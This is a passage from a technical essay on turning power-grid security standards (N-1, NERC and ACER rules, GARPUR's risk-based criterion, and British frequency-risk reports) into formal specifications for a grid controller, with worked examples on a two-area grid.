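European rules explicitly allow the corrective form. To comply with N-1, ACER's methodology provides for preventive remedial actions, which the TSO must activate before a contingency, and curative ones, which it activates straight after. Curative actions take account of temporary overloads and how long the equipment can tolerate them. Both kinds must result from operational planning. Importing 500 MW can therefore comply with N-1 only if the TSO has planned the 100 MW shift in advance, rather than relying on its dispatchers to improvise.

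The joint process for choosing these actions is not yet running in central Europe. Under the 2017 regulation, regional centres are supposed to run an optimiser that recommends the most effective and economical actions across many countries. Each affected TSO then accepts or refuses the recommendations. Coreso and TSCNET (2026), the two centres responsible, report that an older process is still in use. TSOs send in their grid models by 18:00, the centres merge them and simulate outages, and everyone discusses the results in a teleconference at 21:00. The two centres have paused CorNet, their programme to build the new tools. A table in their report lists 2029 as the start date, but they describe the timeline as unconfirmed.

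Germany is building grid boosters specifically for corrective action. These are large batteries that feed in power within seconds of a line failure. The biggest, at Kupferzell in the south-west, belongs to the TSO TransnetBW and will supply 250 MW for an hour. stadt+werk's *Airbag für das Stromnetz* explains that the booster lets existing lines carry more power in normal operation, when it feeds nothing in.

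Energy-Storage.news reported in *German system operators Amprion and E.ON launch ‘world’s first decentralised grid booster’* that TransnetBW and another TSO, TenneT, were both aiming for 2025, TenneT with two 100 MW systems. The regional government approved the Kupferzell battery on 20 March 2024, and TransnetBW (2024) announced that construction would follow shortly. *German TransnetBW and Fluence Energy begin work on Netzbooster in Kupferzell*, by Global Transmission, records the start of work. An earlier project sheet from Germany's grid development plan listed the battery as due to enter service in 2026, but the later *Netzbooster Pilotanlage Kupferzell* gives 2027.

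In the two-area grid, a 100 MW booster battery in B would remove the need for a fast-ramping power station. It could start supplying power within seconds of a failure and continue for an hour while a slower plant starts. To relieve the lines, generators in A must also reduce their output by 100 MW, so the scheme depends on equipment and communications in both areas.

### If the action fails

The four constraints leave out the chance that the corrective action fails. Karangelos and Wehenkel report that several European TSOs see this as a notable gap in their tools. Hidden faults in protection, control and communications have contributed to many blackouts, and often appear only once an initial failure has put the grid under stress. An optimiser makes the problem worse because it plans no more action than necessary. Karangelos and Wehenkel therefore count the whole correction as failed if any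 step fails. If a correction has ten independent steps and each works 99% of the time, the whole correction works only about 90% of the time.

At 400 MW, the two-area grid survives the loss of a line without operator action. At 500 MW, if the 100 MW shift doesn't happen, the two surviving lines exceed their 15-minute rating and may trip, which would leave area B with 200 MW of generation for 700 MW of load. So the two dispatches have the "same security level" only if the correction never fails.

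One reply is to add an automatic backup that could cut off 100 MW of customers if generation hasn't moved by the fourteenth minute. That is far better than a blackout, but it adds load shedding to the permitted responses, and 100 MW is more than the 75 MW that NERC's planning standard allows in the United States, even by exception, after the loss of a single line. Automatic schemes can also do harm when they work as designed, as the one at San Onofre did in 2011.

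Karangelos and Wehenkel's own reply is to decide failure by failure. They divide the list into failures that the grid must survive without help, failures that it may survive through corrective action, and failures that the optimisation doesn't cover. The chance of breaking a limit is then at most

Σ π(c) over the uncovered failures + Σ π(c) × φ(c) over the correctively covered ones

where π(c) is the probability of failure c and φ(c) is the probability that its correction fails. Failures covered preventively add nothing, because Karangelos and Wehenkel assume that settings already in place can't fail. If the total is too high, the method moves more failures into the covered groups.

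Suppose each of the three lines has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any hour, and the correction fails once in a hundred attempts. Running at 500 MW then leads to a failed correction about once in 38 years and saves about $35 million a year if the price gap lasts. In a storm that makes line failures a hundred times more likely, a failed correction also becomes a hundred times more likely, but the saving stays at $4,000 an hour, so an operator might well go back to 400 MW until the storm passes. Whether the saving justifies the risk in either case depends on the cost of a blackout, which a risk-based criterion has to include.

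The calculation also assumes that the correction is available. If B's plant develops a fault, or the communications link to A's generators goes down, imports of 500 MW immediately stop being compliant, although no line has failed and no flow has changed. An AI controller working to the corrective form would therefore have to monitor the plant, the battery and the communications as closely as the lines. Its proof would also have to cover the minutes it needs to bring imports back to 400 MW after any of those three fails.

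## Settle the undefined terms

Even after someone has chosen the failures, limits and responses, anyone translating the standards into logic still has to give a definite meaning to words such as "acceptable", "severe" and "cascading". Another document sometimes supplies the meaning, and otherwise the translator has to choose one, but the drafters left some terms open on purpose.

### Five kinds of blank

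| Kind of blank | Example | Can a formaliser fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| A number left to a named company | "acceptable damping as established by the Planning Coordinator and Transmission Planner" (NERC) | Yes, from the company's own criteria |
| A selection based on expectation | "expected to produce more severe System impacts" (NERC) | By copying the planner's list or choosing to test everything |
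| An open list | "Other events based upon operating experience" (NERC) | No |
| A reference to another norm | "if no national legislation exists, with respect to its internal rules" (ACER) | Only if the other norm gives a number; otherwise someone must choose one |
| A power to depart from the rule | Load shedding "that would normally not be permitted" (NERC) | No, but a person's decision can be an input |

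NERC's planning standard, TPL-001-5.1, requires planners to have criteria for steady voltages, voltage changes after a failure and recovery from a fault. The recovery criteria must include a low voltage and the longest time the grid may stay below it, but the standard sets no minimum value for either. The only violation its table lists for this requirement is having no criteria. A formaliser can copy the numbers from the planner's document, but a proof that uses them shows only that the grid meets the planner's own criteria.

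Planners must also define the criteria they use to identify instability. NERC originally gave this requirement a low risk rating because it considered the task administrative, but raised the rating to medium after FERC questioned it. FERC explained in Order 786 that the task is more than administrative because planners have to "apply engineering judgment and analysis".

Planners simulate the failures they expect to have more severe impacts. A formaliser can't evaluate that expectation, but wouldn't need to if planners had enough computing power to test every event in NERC's table. Simulating the first seconds of every event on a large grid would take a lot of computation.

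More computing power doesn't help with "other events based upon operating experience", because nobody has listed them. Whoever writes the formal specification can leave them out or set a limit on consequences without listing the events, as AEMO does for destructive winds in South Australia.

ACER's test of acceptable consequences can take even ordinary contingencies off a TSO's list. In the two-area grid, losing one line can at worst black out area B, which has 700 MW of load. All three lines stay on the list if the TSO's internal rules allow losses of up to 500 MW. If the limit is 700 MW, the TSO may drop all three, and N-1 would then no longer restrict imports.

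If events beyond planners' control delay a planned upgrade, NERC lets them rely on load shedding that its table normally bans. They must document the problem, the alternatives and what they are doing about it. NERC's examples include a road-widening project that takes land meant for a substation. AEMO may also depart from its own criteria for updating the contingency list, including the bushfire score. A specification can't list every circumstance that would justify a departure, but it can require an authorised person to declare each departure, so that the controller can't exempt itself from the rules.

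### What counts as cascading

NERC's standards forbid cascading after any planning event. NERC's *Glossary of Terms Used in Reliability Standards* (2007) defines cascading as an uncontrolled, successive loss of grid elements that interrupts service widely and can't be stopped from spreading "beyond an area predetermined by studies". The definition doesn't specify how large that area may be.

Suppose one line fails while the two-area grid is importing 600 MW, and the other two lines then trip and black out area B. The outage is not cascading if the study's boundary surrounds area B, because it stayed inside, but it is cascading if the boundary encloses only the substation where the lines end.

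The glossary also had a separate entry for "Cascading Outages". FERC had already warned that some of NERC's new terms were open to several interpretations, and it sent this second definition back to NERC in *Facilities Design, Connections and Maintenance Reliability Standards* (2008), an order issued in December 2007. The same order accepted NERC's definition of an interconnection reliability operating limit, the most serious class of operating limit, even though that definition depended on the phrase "Cascading Outages".

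The current planning standard uses the shorter term and leaves the test to each planner. FERC accepted in Order 786 that planners may use proxies, provided they document them, because simulations can't fully reproduce a cascade. ITC Holdings (2025), which owns transmission companies in Michigan and the Midwest, has a proxy that a program can evaluate. If n more lines or transformers trip after the initial failure, ITC counts the result as a cascading event when

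n ≥ 3, or n ≥ 1 and (load lost ≥ 1,000 MW or generation lost ≥ 2,000 MW)

The totals exclude whatever the initial failure disconnects directly. By this test, the blackout of area B is not a cascading event, because only two more lines trip and at most 700 MW of load is lost. The grid would still fail ITC's criteria, since the surviving lines exceed their emergency ratings.

The difference matters more for extreme events, where planners have to consider remedies only if the study shows cascading. If lines 1 and 3 fail independently at the same moment while imports are 400 MW, line 2 also trips and area B loses power. Under ITC's test, this is again not a cascading event, so the planner doesn't have to consider remedies. A planner who set the threshold at 300 MW of lost load, as one reliability coordinator does for operating limits, would have to consider them.

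### How two companies fill the same blanks

*PPL EU Planning Process, Methodology and Criteria* (2020) sets the equivalent values for PPL Electric Utilities, a Pennsylvania utility in PJM's territory. PPL wrote it for the previous version of NERC's standard, which left the same choices to planners. ITC's values differ between its Michigan companies and ITC Midwest. The table gives the criteria for a 230 kV substation after the loss of a single line, with voltages as percentages of nominal.

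| Criterion | ITC in Michigan | ITC Midwest | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest voltage | 92% | 93% | 92% |
| Highest voltage | 107% | 110% | 105% |
| Largest voltage change | 8%, after automatic equipment adjusts | 8%, after automatic equipment adjusts | 8%, before switched capacitors act |
| Minimum damping ratio | 3% | 3% | As in PJM's manual |

Suppose a line fails and the voltage drops from 100% to 92.5% and stays there until operators act. That passes in Michigan but fails at ITC Midwest. It passes at PPL if operators can then raise the voltage to at least 95%.

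Now suppose the voltage drops from 103% to 94%, and capacitors switch on automatically and raise it to 96%. ITC measures the change after the capacitors respond and gets 7%, which is within its limit. PPL measures the initial drop of 9%, which exceeds its limit. It excludes the capacitors' correction because a voltage collapse could happen instantly, before they respond. Both specifications limit the change to 8% but disagree about this event, so a formaliser has to copy the measuring procedure along with the number.

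The damping ratio measures how quickly power swings die away after a disturbance. At 3%, each swing is about 17% smaller than the one before. ITC gives the 3% figure, along with limits on the size of the swings, but PPL refers its engineers to PJM's manual. A formaliser working for PPL has to look up the criterion there and keep checking it, because PJM could change it without any edit to PPL's document.

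The largest difference is between ITC's own companies. If a fallen tower takes out two circuits, the Michigan companies may shed up to 300 MW of load, but ITC Midwest may not shed any. Suppose lines 1 and 2 of the two-area grid share towers, and operators can shed load within 15 minutes but can't move generation. Under the Michigan rule, the grid could import 250 MW. After the tower fell, line 3 would carry all 250 MW, which is its 15-minute rating. Operators would then shed about 60 MW, because ITC requires such adjustments to bring the flow below 95% of the line's longer-term rating of 200 MW. Under the Midwest rule, imports could not exceed 200 MW, which would cost another $2,000 an hour.

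Michigan's rules are looser in some cases but stricter for bus faults. ITC's Michigan companies simulate a short circuit on all three conductors, while ITC Midwest simulates the milder fault on one. Such differences may suit the two grids, but a formaliser can't use one company's values to define "acceptable" in NERC's standard.

### Translating the text into logic

A rule can have more than one logical form even when no number is missing. An early version of NERC's standard on operating limits allowed operators to interrupt some customers in response to a contingency if conditions were worse than studied, "e.g., load greater than studied". NERC argued that a large error in the load forecast could itself count as a contingency. FERC disagreed and ruled that the permission required both a separate contingency and adverse conditions.

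If demand in area B is far above the forecast on a cold evening but every line is in service, operators could cut off customers under NERC's reading but not under FERC's. FERC worried that NERC's reading could excuse operators who had failed to take timely action before shedding load, and suggested deleting the example. NERC wrote the standard and FERC approved it, yet they read the same five words differently, so an outside translator could easily misread them too.

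Company criteria have similar problems. ITC Holdings requires a damping ratio of at least 3%, then adds that damping "greater than the specified criteria" generally indicates a sensitive area. That makes sense for the accompanying limits on swing size, but not for the damping ratio, where higher is better. An engineer would notice the mistake, but a program that followed the sentence literally would flag grids with damping ratios above 3% as sensitive.

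It can also be unclear whether a rule is binding. ITC mostly writes "shall" for ratings and "should" for voltage dips, but it describes the whole manual as guidelines and accepts deviations for "special, economic or unusual considerations". Any deviation must still meet NERC's minimum requirements. The translator must decide which of ITC's own criteria become constraints and which become warnings for an engineer to review.

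In Dalrymple's proposal for grids, experts translate the rules with help from AI. The verifier would catch a formula that contradicts itself but not a plausible number that the translator had supplied for "acceptable", because the formula would still be logically consistent. A safer translation would keep each undefined term as a named parameter and record who chose its value and from which document. Two engineers could also translate the same clause separately and run both versions on borderline cases, such as the drop from 103% to 94%, to find where they give different results.

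### Whether discretion is a defect

FERC has treated discretion that lets companies relax a rule as a defect, as it did with NERC's first exception for load shedding. Undefined terms are an even greater problem in the specification of a controller that minimises cost, because every lenient interpretation they allow lets it reduce cost further.

NERC defended the revised exception on the grounds that it combined the 75 MW cap with a review of costs and alternatives, so that planners would not treat the cap as the whole test. In practice, any amount below a cap can come to seem acceptable simply because it is below the cap.

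ITC accepts that nobody can anticipate every failure, and uses its listed contingencies as "an effective and practical means to stress the system". A grid that passes these tests probably has enough spare strength to survive many unlisted failures too. ITC's argument is good for grids that engineers plan with general caution, but weaker for a cost-minimising controller, which would use up any strength that the tests don't measure.

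The two-area grid shows how judgment can catch a risk that the voltage criteria miss. Suppose the lines are the very long ones from the voltage-collapse example, the generators in B can spare 200 megavars, and imports are 365 MW. If a line fails, the voltage in B stays at 100%, so the grid passes every voltage criterion in the table above. But the generators are then supplying about 194 of their 200 megavars, and another 5 MW of imports would cause a collapse.

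ITC plans for a margin of at least 5% from voltage instability, but its criteria call for calculating that margin where the voltage change exceeds 8%, and here the voltage has not changed. This case falls under a vaguer instruction to test for voltage collapse "as appropriate" and watch for low reserves of reactive power. An engineer who followed that instruction would see that the generators had almost no reactive power in reserve. A formaliser could add a minimum reserve to the specification, but only after someone had thought of this case.

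Human planners also check each other's use of discretion. Under NERC's standard, planners must send their results to adjacent planners within 90 days and answer any documented comments within another 90. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the grid in the Pacific Northwest, told FERC that neighbouring planners should not be allowed to "second guess" a planner's studies. FERC disagreed because neighbours can spot effects on their own grids. Neighbours could review the values in a controller's specification in the same way, but they could not review the decisions the controller makes every five minutes.

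FERC's treatment of the western grid suggests a way to keep some discretion. The regional rules allow changes to the contingencies that companies study for particular facilities, based on "actual system performance and robust design". The Western Electricity Coordinating Council, the regional body, explained that a change could make a facility's requirements more or less strict, depending on how likely its outage was. FERC approved the arrangement on the understanding that no change would make the criteria less strict than the main standard.

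A controller's specification could work similarly, with a fixed minimum that always applies and an input that lets engineers set tighter limits. Engineers could then respond to an unforeseen danger without rewriting the proof, provided it already covered every limit they might enter. But a tighter limit is not always safer. If area B has no spare generation, lowering the import limit from 400 to 300 MW means disconnecting 100 MW of customers, so the specification must also define who may lift the limit and how quickly the controller must respond.

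## Replace the list with a limit on risk: the GARPUR method

A European TSO adds a fallen tower to its contingency list if it judges that a storm has made the fall likely enough, and AEMO considers doing the same when a bushfire scores 13 points. Neither rule uses the probability of the failure or the cost of the blackout that might follow, whereas a risk-based criterion uses both. The most complete version of such a criterion comes from GARPUR, a research project that the European Union funded from 2013 to 2017. Seven TSOs and 12 universities and research centres took part.

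### What N-1 leaves out

In *A transition roadmap towards probabilistic reliability management*, Rekinger, Hofmann and colleagues (2017) present the project's argument that N-1 takes no account of how likely a failure is or what it would cost. Operators therefore pay all year for protection they need mainly at peak demand, and remain exposed to rare, severe events.

N-1 also leaves out simultaneous failures, which is reasonable only if they are very rare. Suppose each of the three lines has a 0.0001 chance of failing in an ordinary hour and a 0.01 chance in a storm, and there are 50 stormy hours a year. Each line then fails about 1.4 times a year. If that risk were the same in every hour, two lines would fail in the same hour about once in 1,550 years. Because storms concentrate the risk, it happens about once in 66 years, nearly always in a storm, even if the lines' failures are otherwise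 independent. Double failures would be more frequent if the lines shared towers.

Records from Iceland suggest that shared causes of line outages are common there. *Real-Time Weather-Dependent Probabilistic Reliability Assessment of the Icelandic Power System* (Perkin, 2018) analyses 320 unplanned outages of overhead lines between 2007 and 2016. Wind accounts for 32% of the recorded outages, snow and ice for 18%, and both together for 21%. Control-room staff often estimated the cause without an inspection, so the split is rough, but the weather-related outages also cluster in winter. Most of the outages therefore had causes that can strike many lines at once, although the figures don't show how often lines failed together. Power Magazine describes an Icelandic case in which 40 towers failed, at an estimated outage cost of $40 million.

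The criticism is weaker against the European and Australian lists, which already change with the weather.

### The objective and the reliability target

Wehenkel, Karangelos and colleagues (2016), in *Guidelines for implementing the new reliability assessment and optimization methodology*, build GARPUR's criterion from a cost to minimise, a reliability target, and rules for simplifying or relaxing the problem. Wehenkel gives the version for real-time operation. In simplified notation, the operator chooses a preventive action u₀, and a corrective action u_c for each contingency c, to minimise

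f₀(u₀) + Σ π(c) × [f_c(u_c) + Σ π(b | u_c) × D(u₀, c, u_c, b)]

subject to P(D ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − ε

The first sum is over contingencies, and the second is over b, the possible outcomes afterwards, such as the corrective action working or failing. Each π is a probability. The preventive action costs f₀, the corrective action costs f_c, and D is the cost to customers of any interruption. To calculate D, engineers multiply the energy not supplied by the value of lost load (VOLL), the estimated cost to customers of each megawatt-hour they go without.

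The quantity to minimise is the socio-economic objective. The condition below it is the reliability target, a chance constraint that requires the interruption cost to stay at or below an acceptable level δ with probability at least 1 − ε.

The target addresses a problem with minimising expected cost alone, which could lead an operator to accept a very high risk during a few hours, or to leave a small, weakly connected area with most of the outages because protecting it costs more than it saves. Wehenkel and colleagues regard both outcomes as potentially unacceptable to society. But a single target for the whole grid doesn't prevent the second outcome, since a small area's outages might never exceed δ. For plans a year ahead, they suggest that TSOs could use several chance constraints to stop unreliability from concentrating in particular zones or periods.

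A target also needs a time period. Wehenkel, Hofmann and colleagues (2017), in *Results and recommendations towards stakeholders*, give the example of a 99% probability of no severe interruption. If that target applied to each hour separately, it would allow a severe interruption about every four days. Allowing only one every 11 years or so would require an ε of about 1 in 100,000 per hour.

### Which failures to discard

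A grid with 100 components that can fail has about 10³⁰ possible combinations of failures, so nobody can evaluate the sums in full. GARPUR's discarding principle lets the operator ignore a set of failures if their combined risk is small enough:

Σ π(c) × D_max(c) ≤ ΔE, summed over the discarded failures

D_max is an upper bound on the damage a failure could cause, and ΔE is a monetary threshold. The total on the left is a cautious estimate of the residual risk.

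In the two-area grid, suppose a blackout cuts off all 700 MW of load in area B for four hours. At a VOLL of $10,000 per MWh, losing those 2,800 MWh costs $28 million. Let ΔE be $100 an hour, and count two lines failing in the same hour as a simultaneous loss. In calm weather, the chance that two or more lines fail is about 3 in 100 million, so the residual risk is $0.84 an hour and the operator can ignore double failures. In the storm, the chance is about 3 in 10,000 and the risk is $8,340 an hour, so the calculation requires the operator to include double failures, without anyone having to declare that conditions are abnormal.

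This principle suits a verifier well because it gives an upper bound on the total risk, which an ordinary N-1 check does not. It assigns the worst-case consequence to every failure that the controller hasn't examined, so the total can't exceed the assessed risk plus the residual risk, provided the probabilities and the simulated consequences are right. But the bound covers only failures of components in the model, and HOPS's model in 2021 had no busbar coupler.

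### When no decision qualifies

When no available decision meets the target, the relaxation principle raises the threshold from ΔE to ΔE + λ, where λ is as small as possible. The operator then discards more failures, starting with those whose probability multiplied by worst-case cost is lowest, until some decision meets the target.

On the cold evening, area B has only 250 MW of working plant and needs to import 450 MW. If nobody can act after a failure, losing any line would overload the other two and black out area B. Each line's failure carries a risk of $2,800 an hour in calm weather. Raising the threshold from $100 to about $8,400 an hour discards all three failures, so area B can import the 450 MW. The method therefore gives a controller an answer in a case that N-1 leaves to the operator's judgment.

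Whether the relaxation applies depends on whether cutting off 50 MW of customers beforehand counts as an available decision. If it does, and it meets the target, the relaxation never applies. A strict target could then force a guaranteed loss of $500,000 an hour to avoid an expected loss of $8,400. A formal specification would therefore have to state which emergency measures the controller must exhaust before it relaxes anything.

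The N-1 rule is a special case of this framework, as both Wehenkel and colleagues and Perkin point out:

| Part of the criterion | N-1 | GARPUR |
|---|---|---|
| Failures considered | A mostly fixed list of single losses | A list that changes with probability and possible damage |
| Corrective action | Always works | May fail, with a stated probability |
| Target | No interruption after any listed failure | An acceptable outcome with probability at least 1 − ε |
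| Cost minimised | Preventive action | Preventive action plus the expected cost of corrections and interruptions |
| If nothing qualifies | The operator decides | Discard the lowest-risk failures first |

The probabilistic version need not be much slower to solve. On the 73-bus test grid where an ordinary SCOPF took 1,200 seconds, Wehenkel reports that an iterative method for the chance-constrained problem took 220 seconds with ε at 5 in 1,000 and 2,500 seconds with ε at 5 in a million.

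### Proxies for longer horizons

A decision made today affects what operators can do tomorrow, so planning models have to include the operators' later choices. Solving the full real-time problem for every situation that could arise tomorrow would take too long. GARPUR replaces it with a proxy, a simplified model of how the operator would respond.

Karangelos and Wehenkel (2017), in *Probabilistic Reliability Management Approach and Criteria for Power System Short-term Operational Planning*, apply this to decisions made hours ahead. The planner chooses an action u to minimise

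C_P(u) + Σ π(s) × C_R(u, s)

where C_P is the cost of the action, s is a scenario for weather, demand and renewable output, and C_R is the cost that the proxy predicts for real-time operation in that scenario. In every scenario that the planner keeps, the real-time operator must be able to meet the real-time target. The planner may discard scenarios whose combined expected cost is below another threshold.

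Suppose it costs $20,000 to keep a fast-starting plant in area B on standby for ten hours tomorrow. With the plant on standby, the grid could import 500 MW instead of 400, saving $4,000 an hour. The proxy might be a single rule: import 500 MW in calm weather and 400 MW in a storm. If there is a 60% chance that a storm lasts all ten hours, the expected saving is $16,000, so the planner should not pay for standby. If the chance is 30%, the expected saving rises to $28,000, and the planner should pay.

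Planning maintenance a year ahead requires one proxy for day-ahead decisions and another for real-time ones. GARPUR's *A New Approach to Reliable and Affordable Electricity Supply in Europe* (2017) reports that proxies, some based on machine learning, cut computing time by several orders of magnitude. But for a proof, each proxy is another part of the world model to check. If a proxy assumes that the operator will respond better than they really do, the plan will look safer than it is.

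### Is 500 MW worth the risk?

If one in 100 corrections after a line failure doesn't work, importing 500 MW in calm weather causes a blackout about once in 38 years. At $28 million per blackout, the expected loss is $84 an hour, while importing 500 MW instead of 400 MW saves $4,000 an hour. On these figures, the extra imports are easily worth the risk.

In the storm, the expected loss is $8,400 an hour for the same saving, so the operator should return to 400 MW. Corrective N-1 would allow 500 MW in both cases, while preventive N-1 would forbid it in both.

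The next table changes one assumption at a time to find where the decision reverses.

| Assumption | Value used | In calm weather, 500 MW stops paying above | In the storm, 500 MW pays only below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a line fails in an hour | 0.0001 (calm), 0.01 (storm) | 0.0048 | 0.0048 |
| Chance that the correction fails | 1% | 48% | 0.48% |
| Length of the blackout | 4 hours | 190 hours | 1.9 hours |
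| VOLL per MWh | $10,000 | $476,000 | $4,760 |

In calm weather, any one of these figures would have to be about 48 times higher to change the decision. Only the line failure rate is likely to vary that much from one day to the next, so the result depends on the weather. In the storm, the expected loss is only about twice the saving, so a moderate change in any of the other three figures could reverse the decision again.

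Errors can also combine. If the correction fails 10% of the time, the blackout lasts 12 hours and VOLL is $20,000, the expected loss in calm weather is $5,040 an hour and 500 MW no longer pays. The storm might also make the correction less reliable, for instance by damaging the communications link to A's generators. At a 10% failure rate, the expected loss in the storm would be $84,000 an hour.

The failure rate of corrective actions is particularly hard to estimate. An operator can count line outages over many years but has far fewer records of emergency actions, and those mostly come from faults other than the one being assessed, on a grid that has since changed. *A Fast and Scalable Iterative Solution of a Socio-Economic Security-Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (2024) lists both this failure rate and contingency probabilities as data that deterministic methods never needed.

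The same arithmetic gives a probability threshold, which European rules on fallen towers lack. Guarding against the fall of a tower that carries lines 1 and 2 costs $8,000 an hour, which is worthwhile when the chance of a fall exceeds about 1 in 3,500 per hour.

The reliability target can be stricter than the cost comparison. With ε at 1 in 100,000 per hour, and any blackout of area B counted as unacceptable, imports of 500 MW meet the target in calm weather. In the storm, even 400 MW is too much, because the chance of losing two lines in the same hour is about 3 in 10,000. Imports of 200 MW meet the target because one surviving line could carry them. On cost alone, cutting imports to 200 MW would be barely worthwhile, because it would cost $8,000 an hour to avoid an expected loss of $8,340.

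### The pilot in Iceland's control room

*Pilot testing methodologies, models, scenarios and validation approach* (Hamon, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2016) describes plans for eight pilot tests proposed by five TSOs. The project later carried out five studies with real system data. The one closest to live operation was in Iceland, where Perkin ran the method on data from the control room of Landsnet, the national TSO. The model had 85 buses, 107 branches, 71 generators and 65 loads, according to a GARPUR presentation.

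Every few minutes, the program read the state of the grid and updated each line's failure rate using wind observations. It selected contingencies by the discarding principle, assuming that any it left out would at worst cause a total blackout. For each contingency it kept, it simulated automatic protection, load shedding and further line trips, then estimated how long customers would be without power and what that would cost. The program assessed risk but did not choose how to run the grid.

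The assessment was fast enough for a control room. Perkin timed 102 runs with 1,000 contingencies each, five to six times as many as in an N-1 assessment. The runs took an average of 58 seconds on a ten-core desktop server. Over three days in June 2017, the number of contingencies needed to keep the residual risk at roughly the N-1 level varied between about 100 and 500, depending on the weather and which equipment was in service.

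One comparison shows how loosely an N-1 list bounds the risk. With only single failures assessed, the expected interruption cost was between 16,300 and 150,000 krónur an hour (about 100 krónur made a dollar at the time). Assessing about 7,400 contingencies narrowed the range to between 16,700 and 21,700. The lower figure rose by only 400 krónur, so the additional failures contributed very little risk in that case. The comparison therefore also supports N-1, since single failures accounted for at least three-quarters of the risk, but an operator using N-1 alone couldn't have known that.

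A six-hour record from the same month supports the same conclusion. Nearly all contingencies carried a risk below 1,000 krónur an hour, and Perkin concludes that existing methods had dealt adequately with the main risks in normal operation. The case for a risk-based method is stronger in extreme weather, which can make some failures a hundred times more likely, or during maintenance that makes a particular failure much more damaging.

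The weather model was the weakest part. Perkin, Svendsen and colleagues built wind-dependent failure rates from ten years of weather and fault records (*Modelling weather dependence in online reliability assessment of power systems*, 2017). They fitted the model to the first eight years and tested it on the last two. Its overall error was almost the same as a constant failure rate's. For one line, the model twice predicted an hourly failure chance of around 2%, but no failure followed. Perkin attributes part of the problem to fault records that name the line but not where it failed.

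When Perkin applied a later version of the model to a year of hourly data, in most hours the risk was lower than it would be under a constant rate, and in a few it was much higher. The storm example suggests the same pattern, but the calculation assumes the weather model is correct, so it doesn't show that the model identified the right hours.

Operators complained that the display didn't show why the risk had changed. Risk might rise because of wind, heavier demand or a line out of service, and each needs a different response. Perkin added a log of the simulated events after each contingency, and a map plotting probability against cost. Control-room staff also quickly noticed when the program got the consequences of a failure wrong, often because it did not simulate power swings. An automated controller would lack that check unless someone reviewed its simulations.

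### The French and Norwegian comparisons

The most direct comparison of GARPUR with N-1 was a pilot that used 2013 data from south-eastern France. RTE, the French TSO, simulated four rules: no protection against failures, strictly preventive N-1, a probabilistic rule covering single failures, and a probabilistic rule that added some double failures. The program made day-ahead decisions from a forecast, sampled about 100 possible deviations from that forecast, and simulated failures in each.

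GARPUR's *Results from pilot testing using the quantification platform prototype* (2017) reports that preventive N-1 cost more than the probabilistic rule for a very small gain in reliability. Adding double failures also raised costs with little benefit. When the testers assumed higher failure rates, the probabilistic rule came to resemble preventive N-1, as it does in the two-area grid during a storm.

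These results support weighing costs by probability, but they don't cover the full criterion, because RTE implemented neither the reliability target nor the discarding principle. The simulation used the DC model, so it could not detect voltage problems. It also treated every failed corrective action as a blackout, so the results depended heavily on the assumed failure rate of those actions. The testers considered that assumption too strong to be meaningful.

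Norway's TSO, Statnett, used probabilities to compare two ways of reinforcing the supply to the Stavanger area. The less secure option saved about 25%, or roughly €130 million, and the extra investment in the more secure option would have far exceeded the outage costs it avoided. A second Norwegian study, by the research institute SINTEF, found that raising the transmission limits for one region would cut market costs significantly without much change in expected interruption costs. Planners have months to examine the assumptions behind long-term choices like these, but a controller that acts every five minutes would have to rely on probabilities that somebody had checked beforehand.

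### Rare events and the price of an outage

Probability estimates are least reliable for the events that matter most. An operator would need about 34 years without a blackout to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the chance of one in any hour is less than 1 in 100,000. The grid and its equipment would have changed long before then. Engineers can instead calculate the chance from the failure rates of individual components, but the result will be wrong if they omit a shared cause of failure.

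Wehenkel and colleagues accept that their models are valid mainly for conditions that TSOs have already experienced. They argue that the reliability target makes operators cautious enough to stay within those conditions. This only partly resolves the problem, because operators use the same models and probabilities to check whether they meet the target. Perkin suggests basing decisions about rare, severe events on a credible range of probabilities, or on whether a known danger such as a storm is present.

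A range would also suit a verifier. In the two-area grid, a proof that 500 MW is worth the risk in calm weather could cover every line failure rate up to 0.0048 an hour, so the operator would only need to be confident that the true rate was no higher. GARPUR's framework allows this because it can treat some uncertainties by probability and require protection against every possible value of others. *Stochastic Security Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow Using General Polynomial Chaos Expansion* (2025) mixes methods differently, applying chance constraints to demand and renewable output while keeping N-1 for equipment failures.

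VOLL raises a different problem because it depends on who loses power, when and for how long. Where a country has no figures of its own, Wehenkel and colleagues suggest adjusting a similar country's figures for purchasing power, though they would prefer each country to collect its own. In the two-area grid, an error in VOLL would rarely matter in calm weather, because VOLL would have to exceed $476,000 per MWh to change the decision. In the storm, the decision changes at $4,760 per MWh, so the chosen VOLL determines whether the controller cuts imports.

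## Judge risk-based criteria by their use in Britain and Europe

Great Britain has used a risk-based rule for frequency, one part of grid security, since 2021. Frequency falls across the whole grid when a large generator trips. The rule is in daily use and doesn't put a price on lost load. Transmission system operators in the European Union are legally required to propose a much broader method by the end of 2027. The method is still under development.

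### The power cut of 9 August 2019

The British grid normally runs at 50 Hz. If frequency falls to 48.8 Hz, relays disconnect a first block of customers to stop the fall. On 9 August 2019 a brief short circuit on one overhead line caused a voltage dip. Two large generating units tripped when they should have stayed connected, and many small generators on local networks also disconnected, probably because their own protection systems triggered. Frequency fell to 48.8 Hz and more than a million customers lost power.

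The power cut began with a fault on a single line, which any N-1 list would include. But the fault disconnected far more generation than losing that line should have.

Even before 2020, Britain's security standard took rough account of likelihood. It lets the operator lose up to 1,500 MW of supply when two circuits on the same towers fail. In bad weather the limit falls to 300 MW, if this adds no significant cost. Since 2020 the standard has dealt with risk more explicitly, by requiring the system operator to publish a Frequency Risk and Control Report that states which losses it will guard against and justifies the choice by cost and risk. Ofgem, the energy regulator, has to approve each edition, and approved the first on 12 May 2021, according to National Grid ESO's *Frequency Risk Control Report*. National Grid ESO became the National Energy System Operator (NESO) in 2024.

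### How NESO chooses what to guard against

NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025) sorts sudden losses into three classes. For each class, NESO estimates how often the losses happen and simulates how far frequency would move. It counts rises above 50.5 Hz and falls below 49.5, 49.2 and 48.8 Hz. The residual risk at each threshold is

R = Σ π(e), summed over the events e that would still cross the threshold

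where π(e) is the expected number of times a year that event e happens. GARPUR's residual risk multiplies each probability by the damage, but NESO's version only counts events.

NESO then compares the cost of guarding against each further class with the risk this would remove:

| Losses guarded against | Extra cost per year | Falls below 49.2 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Any one unit, plus small generators that trip as a result | – | Once in 7.24 years |
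| Also network faults that disconnect a unit and trip small generators nearby | £278,000 | Once in 7.26 years |
| Also two units at about the same time | £20 million | None in the model |

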